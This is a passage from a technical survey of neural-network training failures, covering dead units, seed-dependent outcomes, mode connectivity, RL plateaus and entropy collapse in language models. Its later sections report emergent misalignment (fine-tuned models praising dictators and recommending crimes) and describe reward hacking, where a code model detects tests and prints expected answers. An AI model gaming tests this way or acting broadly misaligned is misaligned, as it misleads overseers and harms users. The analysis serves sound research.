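Dead units may need a much larger disturbance to recover than duplicate units need to separate. In Joudaki and colleagues' simple networks, duplicates began to separate after a single step with noise 1% the size of the gradient. Vision transformers also left the duplicate state after a small disturbance, but did not move far from it. If each step added random noise of about 0.01 to w and b in the one-unit example, the dead unit would typically need around 20,000 steps to become active.

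Replacing the weights of such a unit is quicker. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation does this during ordinary training:

1. Score each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps.
2. At regular intervals, select the lowest-scoring unit that is older than a set age.
3. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's output does not change if the unit was dead.

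The unit's new activity gives its outgoing weights a gradient, so the unit can start learning again. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512 and eliminated the loss of plasticity. On the ImageNet tasks, it outperformed the other methods. The score does not measure similarity between units, so two active duplicates may both keep their weights, but new units can still restore some of the lost variety.

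Dohare and colleagues compared existing methods on the rearranged MNIST images:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Penalises large weights | Less loss of plasticity, but more units kept dying |
| Shrink and Perturb | Shrinks all weights and adds random noise | Almost no loss of plasticity, if the noise has the right strength |
| Dropout | Switches off random units at each step | Greater loss of plasticity |
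| Online normalisation | Rescales each layer's activity | Better at first, worse later |
| Adam | Adapts the step size for each weight | Severe loss of plasticity, with about 60% of units dead |

Joudaki and colleagues obtained better results with normalisation, which generally kept units active and different in their experiments but did not separate existing duplicates. Dropout separated deliberately created duplicates, but had mixed or harmful effects in a continual learning task. A method that breaks a known symmetry may therefore fail to preserve plasticity over a long run.

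In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) propose an algorithm, syre, that removes almost all the collapsed states that symmetries create, even if the engineer hasn't identified the symmetries. They report better training or performance where such states are a particular concern. A dead ReLU unit does not depend on a symmetry, so syre may not revive it.

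### When a simpler network predicts better

Preventing every collapse could make predictions worse. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden unit on data that were mostly noise. The network had two local minima and a collapsed state at zero. At higher learning rates, SGD left whichever minimum it started in and moved to the collapsed state. On unseen data, this state performed much better than one minimum and slightly worse than the other.

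Chen and colleagues explain how this could help larger networks, using a linear student that learns features of different strengths. If ζ is the strength of the gradient noise, the student never learns features weaker than ηζ²/2. When the training labels contain errors, many weak features are accidents of the sample, so ignoring them improves predictions. But SGD also ignores real features that are equally weak.

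Lowering the learning rate lowers this threshold, and features above the new threshold can grow again. They take longer to recover if SGD has already brought them very close to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted that keeping the learning rate high for a long time, even after the loss had levelled off, would improve a network's final accuracy.

They tested this on the same two kinds of image classifier. The loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Networks trained at that rate for longer before it was lowered to 0.01 had fewer independent units and higher final test accuracy. They did not vary the amount of collapse separately from the length of training, so the longer training could have improved accuracy in another way. Repeating the runs with the same learning rates while preventing units from becoming duplicates would show how much of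 the improvement depends on collapse.

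## Transformers and language models that settle on the wrong solution

A transformer can end training with the wrong solution by stalling at a high training loss without learning the task, or by fitting the training data with a rule its designers did not intend. In the second case, the loss curve looks normal.

A network that settles on a wrong solution may be trapped, or training may favor that solution over others that fit equally well. The network is trapped if weights with a clearly lower loss exist but ordinary training does not reach them from its current weights. Training favors a solution if it usually arrives at that one even though several fit the training data about equally well. More noise or a temporary change to the loss might free a trapped network, whereas changing which solution training favors requires different data, different starting weights or a different training method.

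### Multiplication without the middle digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The model had two layers with four attention heads each, and it was trained on 80,800 examples. Its loss levelled off after 13 epochs, by which point it got 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. Training for 60 epochs gave the same result, and a 12-layer network did no better.

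The accuracy was just as low on the training examples, so the network had not memorised them either. It did not reach the lowest training loss, and therefore also failed on unseen products and at the intended task.

The difficulty lies in the middle of the answer. The network writes the product from the units digit upwards. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the units digit needs only 1 × 5. The thousands digit needs four products, 1 × 5 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48, plus a carry of 1 from the hundreds. The total is 49, so the network has to write 9 and carry 4. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, the running sum at position k is

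ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + (carry from position k − 1), summed over all i + j = k.

The last digit of ĉₖ is the output digit, and the remaining digits form the next carry. The thousands digit depends on all eight input digits, which lie at different distances from it in the text. Bai and colleagues call such connections long-range dependencies.

The loss fell almost to zero immediately for the two lowest output digits and for the highest one, which depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers. The network learned the hundreds digit later and never learned the remaining four.

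To find out what was missing, Bai and colleagues compared this network with one of the same size that succeeded. The second network first trained on examples with the working written out, and the researchers deleted eight more tokens of the working after each epoch until only the question and answer remained. It reached 100% accuracy on unseen products. Two measurements separated the networks:

- **Changing one input digit.** In the successful network, the scores for each output digit responded to the input digits that should affect it. In the stalled network, the middle digits did not respond to some of the earlier digits they depend on.
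- **Reading out the running sum.** A weighted sum of the hidden activity in the second layer predicted ĉₖ much more accurately in the successful network.

The successful network multiplies in two stages. Heads in its first layer each attend to one digit from each number and store information about the product of those digits at the current position in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the necessary products. For the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, the network stores 3 × 5 at the position of the final 5, and 3 × 1 and 1 × 0 at the position of the 0.

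Bai and colleagues then gave the original two-layer network a hint. They attached a linear readout to two of its second-layer heads and added a penalty for errors in predicting the running sum:

L = L_answer + λ × (mean squared error in ĉₖ).

With this extra signal, the network reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written working. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards.

The small network can therefore represent a solution with a much lower loss, but ordinary training did not find it. Bai and colleagues call the stalled state a local optimum, but they inferred this from the plateau without measuring the loss curvature there or any barrier. A saddle point that training escapes slowly would produce the same curve, and 47 more epochs without progress do not rule one out. The gradients for the middle digits did not vanish, but small-batch gradients seldom do, even at a minimum.

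The success of the hint does not identify the state either, because a direction that was flat or uphill under the ordinary loss may lead downhill once the extra term is added. An engineer could add the term to a stalled network's loss for a short time, then remove it and continue with the ordinary loss. Repeating this with shorter and shorter periods would show how far the network has to move before ordinary training can finish the task. The Hessian of the ordinary loss at the stalled point would show whether a downhill direction already existed.

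Bai and colleagues conclude from the 12-layer network that a larger model does not help. But they also cite a two-billion-weight model that other researchers fine-tuned on multiplication until its accuracy levelled off at 95%, so the failure is not absolute.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a row, not from multiplication itself. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, long multiplication needs only local steps, and a model with 321 parameters can do it. This is good reason to think the representation makes the task hard, but it does not explain why one transformer stalled and another succeeded, because both received the same row of digits and differed only in their training signal.

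### Success that depends on the random seed

Researchers usually train one network at each size and draw a curve through the results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained many networks at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. On several tasks, the runs split into two groups.

| Task | Networks | Runs per setting | Result |
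|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 35 digits, tested on 40 digits | 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 heads per layer | 200 | From 3 layers or 2 heads per layer, some runs succeed and others fail |
| Counting sequences of up to 30 numbers, tested on 60 | 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 | With 2 layers of 8 heads, about 25% of runs fail |
| Turning English statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 | With 3 layers, most runs score around 70%; with 6 layers, most score 100% and some 0% |
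| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights | 80 | With 10% exam questions in the training data, one group scores near 0% and the other 25% or more |

An average can hide such a split. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and the share of successes rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% as the networks grow. The average score then rises smoothly from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%, although no network scores near 47.5%. An engineer who trains one network at each size will probably see a sudden jump from 5% to 90%, at a size that depends on luck.

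Average accuracy was misleading on the counting task. It first fell and then rose as the networks became wider, although accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout. The average fell because, for a time, a smaller share of runs succeeded.

Some researchers attribute sudden jumps in ability to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, and still saw the two groups.

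In the addition and counting experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained every network to convergence on the lengths in its training data. One-layer counting networks, for example, were almost perfect at length 30, but all of them failed at length 60. These failures differ from the multiplication network's stall because the networks had found a rule that works for the training lengths but not for longer, unseen ones.

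In the grammar task, a network can learn either of two rules for turning a statement into a question. English moves the main auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network could instead move the first auxiliary in the sentence, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the same answer on the question examples used for training. The network also trained on sentences it only had to copy, whose structure favoured one rule or the other. Networks with six layers almost always applied one rule consistently, but the seed affected which rule they applied. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the wrong one.

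For the MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a trained language model, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and exam questions. The overall training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth group, even though their exam scores had split. The successful runs' scores were modest, given that random guessing scores 25%. The failed runs mostly did not give an answer in the required format.

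A version with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached at least the guessing level on the same mixture. But it trained for five epochs and the smaller model for only two, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

These experiments are evidence that the solution a network tends to reach varies with the seed, but none of them shows that a network was trapped. Zhao and colleagues did not measure barriers or try to dislodge the failed runs. In the synthetic tasks, the training data hardly distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, so training does little to move a network from the wrong rule to the right one. Longer training might still have changed some outcomes, as it does in grokking.

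Seeds seem to matter less for pre-training as a whole. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and finds that training is highly consistent across runs, apart from a few outliers. This fits Zhao and colleagues' result, because runs can progress similarly overall and still differ greatly in a particular skill.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

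Work on mode connectivity suggests that two runs can end with different rules but in the same valley of the loss landscape. Two trained networks, or modes, are connected if a continuous path of low loss joins them in weight space.

A loss with two weights shows why the path need not be straight:

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)².

In an example with two weights, the loss is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are both perfect solutions, but the straight line between them passes through the centre, where the loss is 1. Measuring only along that line would show a barrier of 1, although the path around the circle has none. A barrier on the straight line therefore doesn't rule out another path without one, and a network with millions of weights has far more possible paths than a plane does.

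Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, searched for such paths between image classifiers trained from different random weights. Their method bends a straight line until it lies as low as possible:

1. Place a few intermediate networks at equal distances along the line.
2. Move each one downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that it does not slide towards either end.
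3. Space the networks evenly again, and repeat.
4. Measure the loss between neighbours, and add more networks wherever it is unexpectedly high.

They connected ten solutions for each type of network. The table gives averages for some of them. The values for the path are the highest anywhere along it.

| Network and images | Training loss, solutions | Training loss, path | Test error, solutions | Test error, path |
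|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the loss along the paths is low by comparison. The solutions were distinct, and in the deeper networks any two shared at most 70% of their misclassified images.

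Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity opens these paths. Suppose a network needs two hidden units, A and B, and they must swap roles without raising the loss. With no other units, the network makes errors during the swap. A third unit can prevent these errors by first taking over B's role. B then switches off its output, moves to A's weights and replaces A. Finally, A moves to B's old weights and replaces the third unit. In the teacher-student networks discussed earlier, extra units also turned some bad minima into saddles.

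The paper's title slightly overstates the result. Along the ResNet-56 path on CIFAR-100, the training loss rises to seven times its value at the solutions. This rise could matter under Mori and colleagues' escape law, which depends on the ratio of the two losses, though a better search might find a lower path.

Training also does not necessarily move from one network to another when a low-loss path connects them. On the circle in the example, the gradient is zero everywhere, so gradient descent stays at whichever point it reaches.

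### Text classifiers that follow different rules

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked these ideas to model behaviour. They studied 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, that had been fine-tuned in the same way on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

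A model can do well on MNLI by predicting that one sentence follows from another whenever the two are made of the same words. This shortcut is usually right, but "The doctor paid the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer paid the doctor". HANS, a separate test set, contains many such pairs.

Juneja and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between each pair of models. They used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. For example, if the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, it never rises above its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.1 because of the hump between the two dips.

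The models fell into two groups, the smaller with 12 models. Straight lines between models in the same group had small gaps, while lines between the two groups tended to have large ones.

| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs with the same words but no entailment | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group treated sentences almost as unordered collections of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar, but it still gave the wrong answer on about 70% of these pairs. It also tended to use another shortcut, treating any complete phrase or clause of the first sentence as true. Given "If the train was late, Ana missed the film", such a model would label "The train was late" as true. Neither group showed the intended behaviour, although both did well on the usual test.

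The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Juneja and colleagues found two groups among 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions, but the groups scored almost the same on pairs with scrambled word order (0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1). Relative to the variation within each group, they differed more clearly on ordinary questions. On a grammar task, only one of 48 models stood apart from the rest, and it did better on unfamiliar sentences.

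Juneja and colleagues compared the duplicate-question models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary moved towards the larger group, but models near the centre of either group moved further in. The researchers conclude that the groups are distinct local minima that can trap a training run.

Another of their results is evidence against that reading. In an appendix, they report a curved path between an MNLI model from each group, along which the ordinary loss stays almost constant, and they found such paths easily. The two models therefore lie in one connected region of low loss, and no barrier in that loss keeps a model in its group. Models along the path did worse on the HANS pairs, so the region also contains many networks with poor rules.

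Most runs stayed in their group throughout ordinary fine-tuning, which lasted three epochs for the duplicate-question models. A nearly flat route could explain this, because the training loss would barely push a model along it. Longer runs with different amounts of noise would show whether the models eventually drift.

The groups also depend on where fine-tuning starts. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training, did much better on the HANS pairs and did not form clear groups, although barriers of a similar size remained. Training BERT's output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network reduced the barriers and largely removed the grouping. Both changes give full fine-tuning a different starting point, which may make runs less likely to end in the smaller group.

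These findings show that shared pre-training does not guarantee a straight low-loss path between networks. Engineers commonly assume that it does when they merge models by averaging their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint typically stay in the same basin, so averaging works. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that straight low-loss paths usually require a shared early stage of training or a reordering of the units. The BERT models shared all their pre-training, but Juneja and colleagues still found barriers between them, and found no reordering that removed those barriers.

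### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also teach a language model far more than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

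The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause the broad change. A general tendency to harm the user can account for insecure code given in response to an ordinary request, but in a security course the user asked for that code.

Fine-tuning on other narrow subjects has similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using 168 questions from outside those subjects and eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

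*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open-weight models across thirteen training sets, points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways. It therefore counts misbehaviour only if fine-tuning has increased it and both the question and the content of the misbehaviour fall outside the training subject. If a medical model recommended a dangerous drug in answer to a question about travel, the recommendation would not count, because its content is still medical.

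A broadly misaligned model falls short of the intended behaviour, but it may still have a very low training loss because it gives the narrow answers it was trained on. Calling its state a bad local minimum of the training loss would require finding a solution with a clearly lower loss. Finding a well-behaved solution with the same loss would show only that training had led to the misaligned one instead.

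In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules to try to steer the model into other minima. They found no strong runs that behaved better on broad questions while fitting the training data at least as well. This counts against the idea that an unlucky schedule had trapped the model in a poor state. However, they varied only the schedule and tested one task, so there could be better solutions that no such schedule reaches.

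The original model also matters. Zhang and colleagues could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be from the activity that the same questions produced in the original model, before the narrow fine-tuning. The tendency to misbehave on particular questions was therefore already partly present.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with interventions. It identifies a small set of directions in the hidden activity that four unrelated training subjects share and that exists before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% of the time at the greatest strength. A link with broad misalignment was already measurable at the first gradient step.

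The early link suggests that training favours the broad solution from the start rather than first getting caught in it. Preventing the misalignment shows that it is avoidable, but not that an equally good narrow solution exists. Showing that would also require the altered model to give the narrow answers just as reliably.

Judging whether the broad solution is stable requires comparing it with a narrow solution of equal training loss, because any trained network resists some disturbances. If further training on the same data turns the narrow solution into the broad one without a rise in loss, the narrow solution was not a minimum. If the narrow solution persists until a large disturbance dislodges it, both solutions are stable, and how often training reaches each one reflects a bias in training. The misalignment rates above do not distinguish between these cases.

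### Larger models

None of the experiments in this section used a frontier model, and several used far smaller networks. The multiplication and grammar networks had at most 12 layers, and the largest model Zhao and colleagues used had 1.5 billion weights. They reset only part of an existing model because training hundreds of copies of a large one would cost too much.

Larger networks might fail less often. In most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the share of successful runs grew with network size. But in the grammar task, size also split the runs more sharply between the two rules. Small networks applied neither rule consistently, while larger ones consistently applied one, which could be the wrong one.

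In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the region in which random changes to the weights hardly affect performance, called a basin, expands with model size. Pre-training creates a basin for basic abilities, and fine-tuning creates others for specific abilities, such as mathematics or safety. However, a small change in the worst directions still does great damage to performance, and adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights almost exactly along those directions.

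This weakens a test that works well on small networks. If a disturbed copy of a large model returns to its old behaviour, it is stable against random changes, but a few well-chosen training examples might still change that behaviour. A model's safe behaviour can be fragile in this way, and unwanted behaviour could be too. Chen and colleagues measure basins by what the model can still do, so their results do not show whether a barrier in the training loss surrounds the model.

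Developers can look for hidden splits without repeating pre-training by fine-tuning several copies of one checkpoint with different seeds and comparing them on questions where the intended rule and the likely shortcut give different answers. Similar training losses would not rule out a split, because the BERT models looked alike until Juneja and colleagues tested them on such cases.

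## Reinforcement learning policies that stop exploring

In most of the experiments so far, the training data did not depend on what the network had already learned. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards for the results. Its policy gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that earned more than average. The policy therefore generates its own training data. Once the system stops trying an action, it gets no new evidence about that action, even if it is the best one available.

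The training loss here is minus the average reward, so a policy stuck below the highest possible reward has a training loss above the minimum. If the reward measures what the designers want, the policy also falls short of the intended behaviour.

### A good action that loses ground

A softmax policy gives each action a a score θ(a) and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), summed over all actions b.

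Policy gradient training moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward r̄ fastest. For a single decision, the gradient on an action's score is π(a)(r(a) − r̄). Suppose a policy has three actions and strongly prefers the second-best one, so that its average reward is 0.892:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.108 = 0.00108 |
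| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 × 0.008 = 0.00784 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 × (−0.892) = −0.00892 |

The best action beats the average by much more than the second-best does, but its gradient is smaller because the policy rarely chooses it. Its probability therefore falls at first relative to that of the second-best action.

The second-best action is above average only because the worst one lowers the average. This advantage disappears as the worst action becomes rarer. The best action's probability falls from 1% to just under 0.6%, then starts to rise once it is about 4.5 times that of the worst action. At a learning rate of 0.4, the best action takes roughly 5,000 steps to become the most likely.

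*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 steps just to leave the second-best action.

This is a plateau and not a local minimum of the loss, because slightly raising the best action's probability at the expense of the second-best always raises the reward. But escape is much slower than from an ordinary saddle, because the best action's probability scales both the gradient on its score and the effect of a change in that score on the probability. With only the best and second-best actions available, the delay is about 1,350 steps if the best action starts at 1% probability, and about 125,000 if it starts at 0.01%.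 At an ordinary saddle, starting 100 times closer would add only a fixed number of steps.

### Guaranteed success, exponential delay

Mei and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients always converges to the best policy. After t steps, the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to

1/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. For a single decision among K actions, starting with equal probabilities guarantees that c is at least 1/K. For tasks with many situations, or states, the proof requires training to start from every state with some positive probability. If it omits a state that the policy cannot reach from the others, the gradient there is zero and the policy never improves in it.

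A year later, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task in which the same method takes exponential time or longer, even with exact gradients and equal starting probabilities. The task has at most three actions per state, and its main states form a chain. The method needs a number of steps at least proportional to the total number of states for each of the first two states in the chain. For each later state, it needs at least about the number of steps for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If the first state took 10,000 steps, the third would take at least about a million, the fifth a billion and the seventh 30 trillion.

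The two theorems are compatible because c accounts for the delay. In a chain, an action can look bad until the policy has learned what to do afterwards, and the action's probability shrinks in the meantime. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) also attributes the slow convergence to the best actions having probabilities close to zero. The results of Lee and colleagues and of Du and colleagues on saddle points are compatible in the same way.

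An entropy bonus is a common remedy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and the bonus adds τ times the entropy to the reward. In the three-action example with τ = 0.1, the gradient on the best action's score rises to 0.0056 and that on the second-best becomes −0.0011, so the best action immediately becomes more likely relative to the second-best. Mei and colleagues proved that training with the bonus converges exponentially fast, but to a policy that differs from the optimal one. Here it would still choose the second-best action 27% of the time. Switching off the bonus once the best action is the most likely removes this error.

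### Committing to a worse action

In practice, training estimates the gradient from actions the policy has tried. With some methods, this can cause permanent failure where there would otherwise be only a long delay.

Natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, can stop exploring before it ever tries the best action. In its simplest sampled form, trying an action raises that action's score by η × reward / probability, where η is the learning rate. Suppose η = 1 and two actions have equal starting probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9. If the policy tries the worse action first, that action's probability rises to 86%, then to 95% after a second try and 98% after a third. The probability of trying the better action shrinks so quickly that, from the start, there is a 39% chance the policy never tries it. A lower learning rate reduces this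 risk but cannot eliminate it.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that natural policy gradient and a normalised variant can both fail in this way. The plain softmax update is less prone to it because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. In the two-action example, the chance of trying the other action falls only as 1/n after n tries of the same action. These chances sum to infinity, so the policy eventually tries the other action again.

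Unlike a system in a metastable state, a committed policy gets less noise as it becomes more certain, so waiting does not help it escape. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) attributes the problem to the policy choosing the data it learns from, and suggests choosing the training actions with a separate policy that tries every action often enough.

### Entropy collapse in language models

When a language model writes an answer, each token is an action. Developers train models to reason by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts, such as the correct result of a maths problem. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this training on maths and programming tasks in 11 base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

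Entropy here is the average of −ln π(token) over the tokens the model writes. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. In every run without a method for preserving entropy, it fell sharply at the start and then declined towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test performance over 2,400 steps came in the first 200 steps, and more than 93% of each came in the first 800.

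Performance R followed entropy H closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since H cannot fall below zero, the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, for example, reducing entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise accuracy from 33.5% to 38.9%, and using up the rest would add only about one percentage point.

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms gave the same curve, and the formula's coefficients, a and b, changed smoothly with model size.

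A good fit does not show that low entropy causes the ceiling. Entropy and performance both change quickly and then level off, so a simple curve could relate them even if neither limited the other. The formula also cannot hold for every policy. In the three-action example, a policy certain of the second-best action and one certain of the best both have zero entropy, but their rewards are 0.9 and 1. To move from the second-best action to the best, training must pass through a period when entropy and reward rise together. The formula describes runs that do not make such a switch. Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal, because groups using other models or data not generated by the policy saw different patterns.

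### How the learning signal disappears

Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely, and rises when it reinforces rare ones. Cui and colleagues derived this for a simplified softmax policy and found that the measured changes in a 7-billion-weight model matched it. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions. Models are usually more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so rewarding correct answers lowers entropy more than penalising wrong ones raises it.

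GRPO, a common training method, can then be left with no training signal. It samples a group of answers to each question, often eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the question contributes nothing to the gradient. When the model solves a question 1% of the time, all the answers fail in 92% of groups of eight.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how earlier training can lead to this state. Extending supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate example answers) from 1 to 5.8 epochs lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. During reinforcement learning, the low-entropy model then wrote nearly identical answers, so the rewards stopped varying and the gradient vanished. Before reinforcement learning, all the models could still solve about 90% of the problems at least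 once in 64 attempts, and they differed mainly in how reliably they did so.

An engineer can use the same measurement to diagnose a stalled run. If the model sometimes succeeds when given many attempts but almost never within a group of eight, training lacks useful samples, and larger groups may help. If rewards already vary enough and training still makes no progress, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a loss of plasticity.

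### Can training get past the ceiling?

In Cui and colleagues' runs, the last two-thirds of the training steps brought less than 7% of the improvement. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that the base model already has. Cui and colleagues instead attribute this slowdown to the loss of entropy, and they tested several ways to prevent it.

The entropy bonus, which works well with three actions, worked less well in language models. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and an intermediate one kept entropy steady but did not beat the other methods. According to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), such an explosion produces incoherent text. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any point, and the bonus rewards spreading probability across all of them. A penalty for moving away from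 the original model also kept entropy steady, but it lowered performance.

Two more selective methods worked better. Both find the few tokens whose updates reduce entropy most, which are those with unusually high probability and unusually high reward relative to the rest of the batch. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests:

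| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The upper clipping limit controls how far training may raise a token's probability before the model samples new answers. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 80% to 96%, but a rare token's can rise only from 1% to 1.2%. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that a higher limit helps by keeping more of the updates that increase entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that tightening the lower limit also raises entropy. In Cui and colleagues' runs, raising the upper limit helped early on, but performance later levelled off and declined.

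The 32-billion-weight model could therefore learn more from the same data than it had when it plateaued under GRPO. However, Cui and colleagues found no relation between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* also reports that keeping entropy at a moderate level is not enough, and argues that how it changes during training matters.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this by controlling entropy throughout training. When entropy is below its target, their method leaves answers that scored above average out of the update, and when entropy is too high, it leaves out those that scored below average. A target that starts high and falls slightly in a straight line worked best. They report that performance still levelled off, but only after improving for up to four times as long, and that a model with 4 billion weights outperformed a baseline with 8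 billion.

These results favour entropy control over longer training alone, but they do not settle whether a collapse has to be permanent. A direct test would be to copy a model that has levelled off and train the copies for much longer, some with entropy control and some without. If only the copies with entropy control improved, lost exploration would be the likely cause of the plateau. Preventing collapse may also keep a model's confidence more reliable, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that confidence is a worse guide to accuracy after a more severe collapse.

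### High reward for unintended behaviour

A policy can also earn the highest possible reward without doing what its designers intended. Suppose a model writes programs and its reward is the share of automatic tests they pass. A genuine solution passes 90% of the tests, a broken program passes none, and a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers passes all of them. These are the same rewards as in the three-action example, with cheating as the "best" action.

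If the model starts out writing honest programs 98% of the time, cheating becomes rarer at first. During the long plateau that follows, the policy is stuck below the highest reward but mostly behaves as intended. Mei and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the policy will end up cheating if the gradients are exact and training runs long enough. It is then no longer stuck with respect to its objective, because no other policy earns more reward. This failure is commonly called reward hacking. As with emergent misalignment, the training loss can be very low while the behaviour is wrong.

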